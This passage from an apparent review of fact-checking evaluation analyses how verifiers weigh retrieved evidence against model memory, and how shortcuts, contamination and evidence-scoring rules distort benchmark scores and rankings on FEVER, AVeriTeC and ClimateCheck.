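Most of the tests so far count it as a success when a verdict changes with the evidence, but this is less clearly right when the new evidence is false. For example, a verifier might be given the passage "He played for the Giants and no other team" about Magic Johnson, after learning in training that he played for the Lakers. That conflict is a good reason to doubt the passage. Whether the doubt should affect the verdict depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean.

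Under strict grounding, the verifier judges only whether the passages it received support or refute the claim, and it answers "not enough information" when they fall short. Under best overall judgement, it judges whether the claim is true, using both the passages and its memory, and it may discount a passage when there is reason to think the passage is wrong.

| Claim | Evidence | Strict grounding | Best overall judgement |
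|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | The "13 seasons" sentence | refuted | refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | The invented sentence about the Giants | supported | refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | A sentence about his birthplace | not enough information | refuted |
| Simona Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title | A page about her win in July 2019 | refuted | refuted |

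A perfect strict verifier gets all four rows right under strict grounding but only two under best overall judgement. A verifier with perfect overall judgement gets the reverse scores. A verifier that never reads its evidence and remembers nothing after 2018 gets only the first row right under strict grounding, but three of the four under best overall judgement. A test of overall judgement is therefore a poor measure of reliance on evidence unless it includes many claims on which the model's memory is wrong.

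### The case for each standard

The best argument for strict grounding is that readers can check the verdict by opening the cited page. They can't inspect a model's memory, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether that memory is right. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, by Sun, Shang and colleagues, had DeepSeek-v3 judge claims repeatedly without evidence. The model gave the same verdict every time for 93% of the claims, and about a third of those consistent verdicts were wrong. Strict grounding also shows the operator when the search needs work, because the verifier abstains if the search finds nothing useful. A verifier that answers from memory instead hides the problem until it gets a claim that its memory doesn't cover.

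The best argument for overall judgement is that people ask a fact-checker whether a claim is true, not whether five web pages agree with it. The web contains mistakes, satire and pages written to deceive. If a verifier has to accept whatever it retrieves, anyone who can get a page into the search results can change the verdict. Human fact-checkers routinely use outside knowledge to reject bad sources. Strict grounding also requires some outside knowledge. For example, a verifier must convert 212°F to 100°C to match a claim with a document that uses the other scale, even if no passage gives the conversion.

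Strict grounding seems the better basis for a verdict published with citations, especially for new events. Memory is still useful for detecting possible errors. A system could report that the passages support the claim but conflict with what the model has learned, and then search again or ask a person. The larger Qwen model did something like this when it repeated a false date from edited passages and added a warning. A benchmark that accepts only one label per claim cannot give credit for such a warning.

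### Measuring how a model weighs the two

PAVE, a test built by Sun, Shang and colleagues, measures how verifiers handle conflicts between evidence and memory. A model first judges each claim several times without evidence, answering only "support" or "refute". A claim counts as "known" if all the verdicts agree and "unknown" otherwise. Claims are then sorted into four states by whether they are known and whether the model's verdict is right. Next, the model receives genuine evidence for the claims it got wrong and false evidence for those it got right. GPT-4o produced the false evidence either by swapping names and dates in the real passages or by writing a convincing fake.

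| State | Verdict without evidence | Share of claims, DeepSeek-v3 | Evidence received | Desired reaction | How often DeepSeek-v3 did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-Knows | steady, right | 60.8% | false | keep the verdict | 71.7% |
| Known-Unknows | steady, wrong | 32.2% | genuine | change it | 40.8% |
| Unknown-Knows | varying, right | 3.4% | false | keep the verdict | 44.1% |
| Unknown-Unknows | varying, wrong | 3.7% | genuine | change it | 67.0% |

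The correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that genuine evidence puts right. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that survive false evidence. They combine into a margin:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

This score is the share of wrong verdicts that the model corrects when shown genuine evidence, minus the share of right verdicts that it changes to wrong ones when shown false evidence. An ideal model would score 1.

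The published margins run from +0.235 for DeepSeek-v3 to −0.661 for Llama3-8B, but they don't quite follow this formula. Each is the sum of two margins, one for known claims and one for unknown claims. DeepSeek's two margins are 0.12 and 0.11. The sum can range from −2 to +2, and it gives both groups the same weight even if one has very few claims. The next table also applies the formula to all of a model's claims together, using the paper's rates.

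| Model | Right without evidence | Correction rate | Persistence rate | Margin, all claims | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 43.5% | 70.2% | +0.14 | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 52.2% | 55.0% | +0.07 | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 53.3% | 49.2% | +0.02 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% | −0.17 | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% | −0.11 | −0.190 |
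| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 27.0% | 39.8% | −0.33 | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 33.7% | 30.7% | −0.36 | −0.661 |

The models still differ a lot, and DeepSeek and Llama are still at the same ends of the range. Mistral's 14.7% is odd, since random guessing would get about half of these two-way verdicts right.

PAVE assumes that a model should give its best overall judgement. It prompts models for a verdict "[b]ased on the provided information and your internal knowledge" and doesn't allow abstention. When the false evidence clearly contradicts the claim, a perfect strict verifier would follow it every time, so its persistence rate would be 0%. With a correction rate of 100%, its margin would be zero. A model that ignored all evidence would have a persistence rate of 100% and a correction rate of 0%, which also gives a margin of zero. A margin near zero can therefore mean complete reliance on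 the evidence, no reliance, or something in between.

A strongly negative margin is stranger, because it means false evidence changes more verdicts than genuine evidence. Sun and colleagues describe Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini as stubborn, but Llama changed 69% of its correct verdicts when given false evidence. In a second test, on true claims about events after its training ended, Llama corrected 97% of its wrong verdicts when given genuine evidence. One possible explanation for the negative margin is that the false evidence was clearer. GPT-4o wrote many of the false passages specifically to refute or support the claim, while the genuine ones came from existing datasets and may not always settle it. The margin would then partly measure how well each passage addressed the claim.

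Swapping names and dates can also produce a passage that doesn't refute the claim. In one of the paper's examples, the edit moves American air strikes from Yemen in March 2025 to Oman in March 2026, so the new passage describes a different event. A model may keep its verdict because it read that passage carefully.

Even if the goal is the best overall judgement, how much a model should stick to its verdict depends on how often retrieval goes wrong. Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. DeepSeek's steady verdicts were right about 65% of the time. Out of 1,000 of them, about 277 would be wrong where the evidence was right, and 131 would be right where the evidence was wrong, so DeepSeek should follow the evidence when the two disagree. Qwen3-32B's steady verdicts were right 89% of the time. About 91 would be wrong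 where the evidence was right, and 177 would be right where it was wrong, so Qwen should trust its memory. Its memory would probably do worse on new claims, though, because PAVE's older claims come from public datasets and may have been in its training data.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose between evidence and memory. They sample the model's verdict several times with the evidence and several times without it, and fall back on memory if the evidence makes the model's probabilities much less stable. With Qwen3-32B, this method was right 63.0% of the time, averaged over false and genuine evidence. The same model had judged 87.7% of PAVE's claims correctly from memory, so on comparable claims it would have done much better by ignoring the evidence. Stability is also a weak sign of truth, because well-written false evidence can make a model's answers perfectly stable.

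### No evidence, poor evidence and gold evidence

Evidence can lower a verifier's score even when it is true. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same claims three times with the same prompt: without evidence, with three passages from a simple keyword search, and with the gold evidence. They also tried a version in which the model could ask for a second search. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, in percent.

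| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 / 69.0 | 69.1 / 60.3 |
| Retrieved passages | 38.1 / 36.6 | 60.0 / 59.6 |
| Retrieved passages, second search allowed | 47.6 / 43.2 | 56.4 / 55.5 |
| Gold evidence | 87.3 / 71.2 | 70.9 / 63.1 |

On AVeriTeC, Claude judged 51 claims correctly from memory, 24 with the retrieved passages and 55 with gold evidence. On ClimateCheck, it judged only one more claim correctly with gold evidence than with no evidence. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. Only the evidence changed, so the retrieved passages must have caused the drop from 51 to 24 on AVeriTeC, but we can't tell from these scores what Claude did with them.

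The passages may have misled Claude into wrong verdicts. Or Claude may have seen that they didn't settle the claim and answered "not enough information", as strict grounding requires. In that case, part of the fall would come from Claude following the grounding rule, because the benchmark marks that answer wrong whenever the annotators, who had better evidence, reached a definite verdict.

Several results fit this second reading. The passages were often insufficient. Across the whole AVeriTeC test set, the same search placed only about 13% of the annotated evidence in its top five results. The fall was 43 points on AVeriTeC, where few claims are labelled "not enough information", and only 9 points on ClimateCheck, where many are and abstaining is more often counted as correct. Other models also abstain readily when the evidence is insufficient. When the four open models received evidence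 belonging to other claims, they gave a definite verdict on no more than 14% of the claims they were checking.

The results for two Llama models support the same conclusion. Usmanova and colleagues used the same prompt to test each model with and without retrieved passages, then replaced those passages with gold evidence. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Adding retrieved passages, Llama 8B | Adding retrieved passages, Llama 70B | Replacing them with gold evidence, Llama 8B | Replacing them with gold evidence, Llama 70B |
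|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

The gain of 14 to 22 points from gold evidence shows that better retrieval would help. But on AVeriTeC, retrieved passages helped both Llama models even though their search method found slightly less of the annotated evidence than Claude's did. Poor retrieval alone can't explain why one model lost 43 points and another gained 7. Differences in the models or their prompts must also have affected how the models used weak evidence. This comparison is only approximate because the Llama tests used more claims than the Claude test.

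Some of the Llama figures are less informative than others. Llama 70B gained 20 points on ClimateFEVER mostly because it stopped labeling so many claims refuted. Without evidence, it had given more than 85% of them that label. Its loss on ClimateCheck is doubtful, because the paper reports 34.5% accuracy with retrieved passages but elsewhere reports an F1 above 41% for every label, which is impossible at that accuracy.

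There is also evidence against the obedience reading. Claude's prompt was the same in all three conditions, and Claude gave many correct verdicts without any evidence, so the prompt evidently didn't forbid the use of memory. When Claude could ask for a second search, it did so for only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 33 verdicts wrong, at least 17 of them on claims where it hadn't asked for more evidence. That is surprising if Claude had noticed that the evidence was poor, although it may have answered "not enough information" instead of searching again.

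Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy when a model can't abstain. Bernardelle and colleagues allowed only the verdicts "supported" and "refuted", and placed the gold evidence within text from Wikipedia's article about llamas. On ClimateFEVER, Qwen2.5-7B got 75% from the claim alone and 79% with just the gold evidence. When the evidence came four fifths of the way through a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 44%, and at 16,000 tokens it was 33%. Averaged over the three datasets, the newer and larger Qwen3-32B stayed above its claim-only score wherever the evidence was placed. Claude is probably closer to Qwen3-32B.

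The published data don't show which of the two readings is right. Usmanova and colleagues don't break down Claude's results by label or print its prompt. The prompts they do print, for Llama, define every label by what the evidence shows, which is close to strict grounding. They found that language models answer "not enough information" too often on informal and scientific claims, but answer "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, where Claude's score fell most. Claude can't have abstained throughout, because then it would have got only a few of the 63 claims right instead of 24. Counting its "not enough information" answers would largely show which reading is right. It would be better still to run the test twice, telling the model once to use only the passages and once to use everything it knows, and score each run by its own standard.

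### Tracing an error to its step

Pavlíček and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by recording what happens between the search and the final verdict. For each claim, they check five things:

1. Does the collection contain the annotated evidence?
2. Is that evidence among the passages the search returned?
3. Is it in the packet of at most eight passages that the verifier reads?
4. What verdict does the verifier give?
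5. Do automatic checks then change that verdict?

The checks can only change a verdict to "not enough information". A definite verdict needs at least one passage that the verifier itself rated as pointing the same way. "Supported" also requires the evidence to cover the whole claim, and "conflicting evidence" requires passages on both sides. Claims about what somebody said also go through the second model call described earlier.

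In the Labor Day example, the decisive sentence passed the first three steps. At the fourth, the verifier entered "supported" even though it had rated that sentence as refuting the claim. The checks could only change this wrong verdict to an abstention, and searching again could not have helped. A rule that took the verdict from the passage ratings would have given the right answer for this claim and the four others like it.

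Pavlíček and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 293 claims, using both small and full collections of evidence. The small collections contained only annotated evidence, so that evidence was almost impossible to miss. The full collections were all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, thousands of archived web pages. The table shows the number of wrong verdicts on claims that have annotated evidence.

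| Where the trace first breaks | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search did not return it | 0 | 28 |
| Left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| System failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

Both conditions produced many errors, but mostly at different steps. A better search could have fixed almost none of the errors with the small collections, whereas most errors with the full collections occurred when evidence was missing. The AVeriTeC counts aren't strictly comparable, because in the full collections "complete" only means that the packet contained some passage from every cited page.

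The 34 claims wrongly labelled "not enough information" come from the small collections, and 33 of them had complete evidence. The checks overturned 18 definite verdicts. The quotation check overturned eight of these, seven of which had been correct. Words on a list of reporting verbs triggered this check. The word "declared" triggered it in a claim that officials had declared Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case by a certain date. Another claim said that a share of revenue "goes to states", and the software treated "states" as a verb.

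The two standards come up again in the verifier's own 15 abstentions. On four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators answered "refuted", but the verifier abstained on the grounds that the passages did not address the event itself. On a FEVER claim that a film was a horror film, it did not accept the description "science fiction" as a refutation. These answers are defensible under a very strict grounding standard. They count as errors because the annotators allowed more inference, and nobody had told the verifier how much was allowed. Claude proposed these finer categories and no person independently checked them, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved outputs.

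### When the evidence really is insufficient

A verifier that abstains too often on complete evidence may still fail to abstain when it should. The two Wikipedia datasets in this study include 65 claims labelled "not enough information". For 39 of them, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, and the system got only one wrong. For the other 26, the collection contained evidence for a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. Abstaining is easy when the passages are off topic, but much harder when they are on topic and leave out the decisive fact. Tests that swap in passages from other claims therefore overstate how well verifiers abstain. Fact-Ablated Evaluation is a harder test of abstention because the sentences that remain are usually still about the claim's subject.

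With all of Wikipedia available, the system got only 14 of the 65 claims right, compared with 49 before. In 48 of the 51 errors it gave a definite verdict. These 65 claims account for almost all of the fall in accuracy on the Wikipedia datasets. The model may have read too much into related passages, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the 48 verdicts, and some may rest on a sentence that the annotators never found.

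It is not clear that a larger model would help. When ten models judged the same packets, each answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims with a definite label. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the fewest such answers, at 17, while two larger Qwen models had 37 and 28. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the packets were complete, so some of the abstentions may be right. They cite Joren and colleagues, who found that small models abstain or make mistakes even with sufficient evidence, while large ones tend to answer when they should abstain. In the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with missing or conflicting evidence.

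### What end-to-end accuracy hides

End-to-end accuracy compares only the final verdict with the label, so it doesn't show which part of the system caused an error. In the small collections, the system had 71 of 100 AVeriTeC verdicts right before the checks and 65 after them. Its frequent abstentions on refuted claims make the model look overcautious, but rewriting one of the checks would help more than replacing the model.

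Accuracy also doesn't show whether more searching is worthwhile. On the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches delivered complete evidence for fewer claims than a single search did, even though it made roughly eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

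When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single-search run on the full collections, the verifier received the same input for 292 of the 293 claims, yet 32 verdicts changed. The number of correct verdicts rose only from 151 to 152. A difference of a few points between two systems, and any ranking based on it, may therefore mean very little.

Correct verdicts need tracing too. For 60 AVeriTeC claims, at least one page that the annotators had cited was missing from the full collection, but the system still judged 23 of these claims correctly. It may have found other pages that were just as good, known the answers already, or guessed. The trace can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include the verdict the model would have given without evidence. Asking for that verdict would take one more model call per claim and would show which correct answers the model could have given from memory.

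## How much do shortcuts change scores and rankings?

Scores vary more or less randomly between repeated runs of one system, but a shortcut favours the same systems every time, so it can rank them in the wrong order.

Suppose a benchmark labels each claim supported or refuted, and 40% of the claims contain a cue, such as "did not", that predicts the right label 90% of the time. System A follows the cue wherever it appears, so it scores 90% on those claims, and it scores 70% on the rest. System B uses the evidence for every claim and scores 75% on both groups. System A's total is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%, three points higher than System B's.

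Now suppose someone rewrites the claims so that the cue appears equally often with each label. A drops to 50% on the cued claims and to 62% overall (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70). B still scores 75% and leads by 13 points.

The share of cued claims decides who wins the original benchmark. If that share is s, the two systems tie when

90s + 70(1 − s) = 75

This gives 20s = 5, so s is 25%.

| Claims with the cue | A, cue right 90% of the time | A, cue right 50% of the time | B |
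|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 68 | 75 |
| 25% | 75 | 65 | 75 |
| 40% | 78 | 62 | 75 |
| 60% | 82 | 58 | 75 |

When 40% of claims contain the cue, A also loses its lead if the cue is right less than 82.5% of the time. If both models followed the cue, their scores would both be too high, but the shortcut would no longer favour A. Inflated scores are therefore weaker evidence of a problem than a changed ranking.

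BERT's results on the symmetric test set somewhat resemble this example. BERT led NSMN by 4.4 points on FEVER but trailed it by 0.4 points on the pairs that Schuster and colleagues wrote. That gap is about three of the 717 new pairs, too few to show that the ranking reversed. BERT did lose its lead, perhaps because it had learned FEVER's cues better than NSMN had, but the choice of examples that NSMN had judged correctly may also have affected the comparison.

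### Contaminated and clean claims

He and colleagues looked for the same effect with memory as the shortcut. They ran DEFAME, a fact-checking agent that searches the web in several rounds, with six language models on their 901 claims from late 2025. For each model, they compared scores on the claims it could apparently check from memory with scores on the rest. They also scored all six models on 154 claims that none of the three similarity measures had flagged for any model. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, with ranks in brackets.

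| Model | Contaminated claims | Clean claims | Drop | 154 shared clean claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.2 (1) | 49.9 (4) | 11.3 | 48.8 (4) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.1 (2) | 52.5 (3) | 8.6 | 50.9 (3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7 (3) | 52.8 (1) | 4.9 | 51.7 (2) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.5 (4) | 47.2 (5) | 10.3 | 47.0 (5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4 (5) | 46.8 (6) | 9.6 | 39.1 (6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8 (6) | 52.6 (2) | 2.2 | 55.9 (1) |

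Every model did worse on the clean claims. He et al. tested each drop by repeatedly redrawing the claims at random. The drops were statistically significant for four models, but not for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek.

The largest drop, 11.34 points, is the gap between contaminated and uncontaminated claims. It overstates how much contamination inflates a benchmark score, because only 17% to 29% of the claims were contaminated. Overall accuracy is inflated by the contaminated share times the accuracy gap. This is 3.2 points for Qwen (0.293 × 10.9) and between 1.0 and 2.4 points for the other five models.

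The change in ranking is less certain than the drops in score. The tests covered each model's drop, not the differences between models, and the top three on the clean claims are only 0.3 points apart. Each model also has its own contaminated and clean claims, so the first two rankings compare scores on different test sets. The shared set avoids that problem and gives the same order as the clean claims, except that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 swap the first two places. But it has only 19 supported claims, so one claim can change macro-F1 by more than a point.

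The models' accuracy ranking is nearly the same on contaminated and clean claims. Two pairs of adjacent models swap places, and each pair is nearly tied in one of the two groups. On the clean claims, GPT-5.2 ranks first by macro-F1 and last by accuracy, so the choice of metric changes its rank more than contamination does. On the shared set, always answering "refuted" would get 68.2% accuracy, while the best of the six models got 63.6%.

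Memory may not explain the whole drop either. A fact that a model remembers well is probably well documented, so any system could find and check it more easily. He and colleagues showed that the two groups of claims are similar in topic and style, but this is little evidence that they are equally hard to check. They also found that Qwen's search queries turned to a new aspect of the topic 0.89 times per contaminated claim and 1.24 times per clean one, and Gemini 3.0 Pro showed the same pattern. They think that memory led the models straight to the right evidence, but the pattern would be the same if that evidence were simply easier to find.

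Scoring each model on claims contaminated only for other models would be a useful control. If a model did equally well on those and on claims contaminated for it, the claims were just easy. Lu and Setiawan's 6.3-point gap between early and later evidence has a similar weakness because their two conditions also differed in how much evidence the model received.

### Different winners on four datasets

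Usmanova and colleagues compared three kinds of system on AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. The first were claim-only models trained on each dataset, including the word-counting classifier and Longformer, a language model built for long texts. The second were Llama models given retrieved passages. The third were AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, which do their own searching and were among the best systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The paper calls them the winner and runner-up, although SANCTUARY officially came third.

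These are their macro-F1 scores, in percent.

| System | Reads evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | no | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer | no | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 70B with passages | yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

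On SciFact, SANCTUARY scores 26 points higher than Longformer. On ClimateCheck, both claim-only models score far higher than the two competition systems. Even on AVeriTeC, the dataset of the competition it won, AIC CTU only matches the score of a classifier that counts the words in the claim, although AIC CTU's accuracy is five points higher.

The ClimateCheck scores reported for the competition systems are probably too low. The paper's F1 scores for individual labels average higher, at 51.0% for SANCTUARY and 41.1% for AIC CTU. Another table gives SANCTUARY a score of 46.0% for correct verdicts with adequate evidence. That score cannot be higher than its accuracy on the same claims, which the paper reports as 37.0%. With the higher figures, the claim-only models still score better, but by about ten points instead of nearly thirty.

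Which of the two competition systems ranks higher also depends on the metric. Each cell gives SANCTUARY's score, then AIC CTU's. The AVeriTeC score counts a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 70.9 / 60.6 | 48.2 / 37.1 | 22.0 / 53.6 |
| SciFact | 70.2 / 56.6 | 70.0 / 48.2 | 49.0 / 39.0 |
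| ClimateCheck | 37.0 / 39.7 | 31.5 / 28.7 | 46.0 / 0.0 |
| ClimateFEVER | 44.6 / 45.2 | 38.9 / 33.6 | 32.5 / 14.9 |

### Which of these changes come from shortcuts?

The systems and claims stay the same within a row, so the changes there are due to the metric. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY's verdict accuracy is ten points higher than AIC CTU's, but its AVeriTeC score is less than half of AIC CTU's.

A system's results can change between datasets for several reasons. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts to search, while ClimateCheck has 394,269. AIC CTU's top five results contained 73% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact and 10% on ClimateCheck, and SANCTUARY's contained 65% and 12%. ClimateCheck's claims are also informal, while the abstracts are written in scientific language. Testing the two systems with the gold evidence would have separated poor retrieval from trouble with the language, but the study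 did not do this.

A competition on ClimateCheck suggests that retrieval is a large part of the problem. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system used a general-purpose language model with no training for the task. Its F1 score was 74.0%, counting only the retrieved abstracts that annotators had labelled. That score weights labels by how common they are, so it isn't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above. But the result shows that a language model can judge many of these claims when it has a relevant abstract.

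Longformer and the word-counting classifier topped the ClimateCheck ranking by using shortcuts, since they received no evidence. But shortcuts didn't necessarily lower the other two systems' ranks. The claim-only models had trained on ClimateCheck, while the competition systems were built for another dataset, so training on the right data could account for part of the lead. Training one model twice on ClimateCheck, with and without the abstracts, would remove that difference in training data.

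The claim-only models may also have benefited from seeing test claims during training. ClimateCheck labels pairs of a claim and an abstract, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues count 4,927 such pairs but only 958 different claims. Most of the 3,199 "claims" that Usmanova and colleagues list must therefore be repeats. Their 7,675 ClimateFEVER "claims" are exactly five times the 1,535 in *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), the paper that introduced that dataset. If Usmanova and colleagues divided the pairs at random, most test claims also appeared in the training data with other evidence. A claim-only model could then memorize the usual label for each claim without learning any general cue. ClimateFEVER would have the same problem, but its claim-only gain was much smaller, so the repeated claims probably don't explain all of the gain on ClimateCheck.

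Labels for pairs of claims and abstracts can also penalise a system that does its own searching. The system may find an abstract that supports a claim the annotators labelled "not enough information" after reading a different abstract.

### How large does a gap have to be?

Usmanova and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from gaps below about five points, because wrong or debatable labels could explain them. They took 40 verdicts scored as errors and had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess whether the verdict or the label was wrong. Both models judged the label wrong or the case debatable for 38% of the errors. The two models agreed on 72% of the cases (kappa 0.55).

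With only forty errors sampled from four datasets, the true share could easily be anywhere between a quarter and a half, even if the two judges were always right. No person checked their judgments. The paper also doesn't derive the five points from the 38%. If a system gets 40% of claims wrong and 38% of those errors are doubtful, at least 15% of all labels are doubtful. How much this affects the gap between two systems depends on whether they treat the doubtful claims differently. Purely random label errors usually make gaps smaller.

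So the five points are a rule of thumb, though a sensible one. Label faults can reorder systems with close scores, as happened when Seo and colleagues cleaned up their benchmark items. Chance in the choice of test claims has an effect of similar size. With 300 claims, a score of 50% has a margin of error of almost six points either way.

By this standard, the claim-only lead on ClimateCheck is large enough to take seriously, even after the correction. The 0.6-point accuracy gap between AIC CTU and SANCTUARY on ClimateFEVER is too small, and so is system A's three-point lead in the invented example, although the shortcut behind that lead is real.

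### Credit only for verdicts with evidence

FEVER and AVeriTeC both have scores that depend on evidence as well as verdicts. Under the FEVER score, a system earns a point for a supported or refuted claim only if it gives the right verdict and submits a complete set of gold evidence sentences. Claims labelled "not enough information" need only the right verdict. Thorne and colleagues' first system for FEVER got 50.9% of verdicts right but scored only 31.9% under this rule.

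FEVER can check evidence by comparing sentence numbers, but AVeriTeC's evidence consists of questions and answers, which two people will rarely word the same way. The original AVeriTeC score, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues used for the 2024 competition, therefore measured word overlap. It compared the system's first ten questions and answers with the annotators', using the matching procedure that He and colleagues borrowed for their contamination score. A correct verdict earned a point only if the resulting score was at least 0.25.

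Suppose the annotators wrote three questions, and the system's best matches have similarities of 0.40 and 0.25 for two of them and nothing for the third. The average is 0.65/3, or 0.22, and a correct verdict scores nothing. If the system submits its second question and answer twice, the copy can be matched to the third annotated question. A similarity of only 0.11 for that match would raise the average to 0.253, and the same verdict would then score a point. When the organisers added two extra copies of every question to their baseline system's output, its AVeriTeC score rose by half a point.

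The overlap measure also had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the evidence. For ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence the system's evidence covered, the correlation was 0.005. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) replaced the measure for the next competition with a language model that splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and counts how many the system's evidence supports. A correct verdict earns a point only if more than half of the facts are supported. The correlation with people's ratings of coverage rose to 0.40, which is still modest.

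### The 2025 competition

The new rules also required systems to run on a single graphics processor and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The test set had 1,000 claims from 2024. AIC CTU won with an AVeriTeC score of 33.2%, followed by HUMANE with 27.1% and SANCTUARY with 25.3%. The winner in 2024 scored 63%, but it was tested on different claims, with the old evidence measure and without these hardware limits, so the figures don't show that systems got worse.

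*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), the paper on the winning system, gives both versions of the score for seven of the entries. The scores here are in percent, with the rank in brackets.

| System | New score | Old score |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 33 (1) | 41 (5) |
| HUMANE | 27 (2) | 45 (4) |
| SANCTUARY | 25 (3) | 16 (7) |
| FZIGOT | 24 (4) | 46 (3) |
| EFC | 20 (5) | 49 (2) |
| Checkmate | 20 (6) | 38 (6) |
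| Organisers' baseline | 20 (7) | 50 (1) |

The verdicts are the same in both columns, but changing the evidence measure moves the baseline from first place to a tie for last. Usmanova and colleagues used the old measure, which helps explain why SANCTUARY did badly on AVeriTeC in their table. The new order is more believable because when people rated a sample of the evidence for coverage on a scale from 1 to 5, AIC CTU averaged 3.6 and no other system averaged more than 2.9.

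### Finding evidence without relying on it

Even a better evidence measure can't show whether the verdict came from the evidence, because the search component can find the right pages while the verifier bases its verdict on the claim's wording, memory, or the most common label.

The published results show that AIC CTU would have scored high enough for second place in 2025 if it had kept its evidence and answered "refuted" for every claim. In the test set, 71.9% of the claims are refuted, and AIC CTU earned its point on 40% of those. It would have kept all those points, for a score of at least 0.40 × 71.9%, or about 29%, even though its verdicts would not have depended on the evidence. Akhtar and colleagues note that favouring "refuted" is an advantage in this competition.

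Real systems also seem to have given verdicts their evidence did not justify. Human raters read a sample of the evidence that systems had submitted and chose their own verdicts from it. In 2025, the raters chose "not enough evidence" in 37 cases, and the systems had answered "supported" or "refuted" in 26 of them. In 2024, the systems had done so in 49 of 68 such cases. Many of the raters belonged to competing teams, and some may have been too strict. A verdict that its evidence does not justify can still earn full credit if it matches the label and the automatic judge accepts the evidence.

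Some systems in the 2024 competition had a language model write the answers first, then searched for documents to support them. The rules allowed this deliberate post-rationalisation. The organisers checked a sample of answers from the top four systems by hand and found that the documents mostly supported them, but a document can support an answer that didn't come from it.

Memory could have helped the 2025 winner too. It used Qwen3-14B, whose training data probably runs to March 2025, after the last test claim. Its prompt required facts to come from the sources, but also asked for the most likely verdict "according to your best knowledge". The organisers also ran the system with GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, before any of the test claims. That version scored 31.8%, only 1.4 points less. So remembered outcomes were probably not a large part of the winning score, unless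 GPT-4o-mini is better at the task in other ways. Both models also have older background knowledge, which could still have helped.

Requiring evidence stops a pure claim-only model from winning, because it has no evidence to submit, but anyone can add a search component to such a model. Suppose systems A and B from the invented example share a search component that finds adequate evidence for 60% of claims, whether or not they contain the cue. A now scores 0.6 × 78, or 46.8%, and B scores 0.6 × 75, or 45%, so both scores fall but A still ranks first.

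## Can shortcuts be removed from the data or trained out of the model?

To keep a system like A from winning, researchers have to either stop the verifier from learning the cue or build a dataset without it.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

In FEVER's training claims, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, so a model can learn to use the phrase as a cue for that label. To counter this, Schuster and colleagues gave the exceptions more weight in training. Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not", of which 83 are refuted, 10 are supported and 7 have the label "not enough information". If each supported claim counts 8.3 times and each "not enough information" claim counts 11.9 times, all three labels have the same total weight, and "did not" no longer predicts the label.

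Most claims contain several phrases, so a weight that fixes one phrase can upset another. Schuster and colleagues solved for all the weights at once, before training the verifier. Claim i gets the weight 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ can't be negative. For each phrase j and label c, let bⱼ(c) be the share, by weight, of the claims containing j that have label c. The best weights minimise

Σⱼ max over c of bⱼ(c) + λ‖α‖

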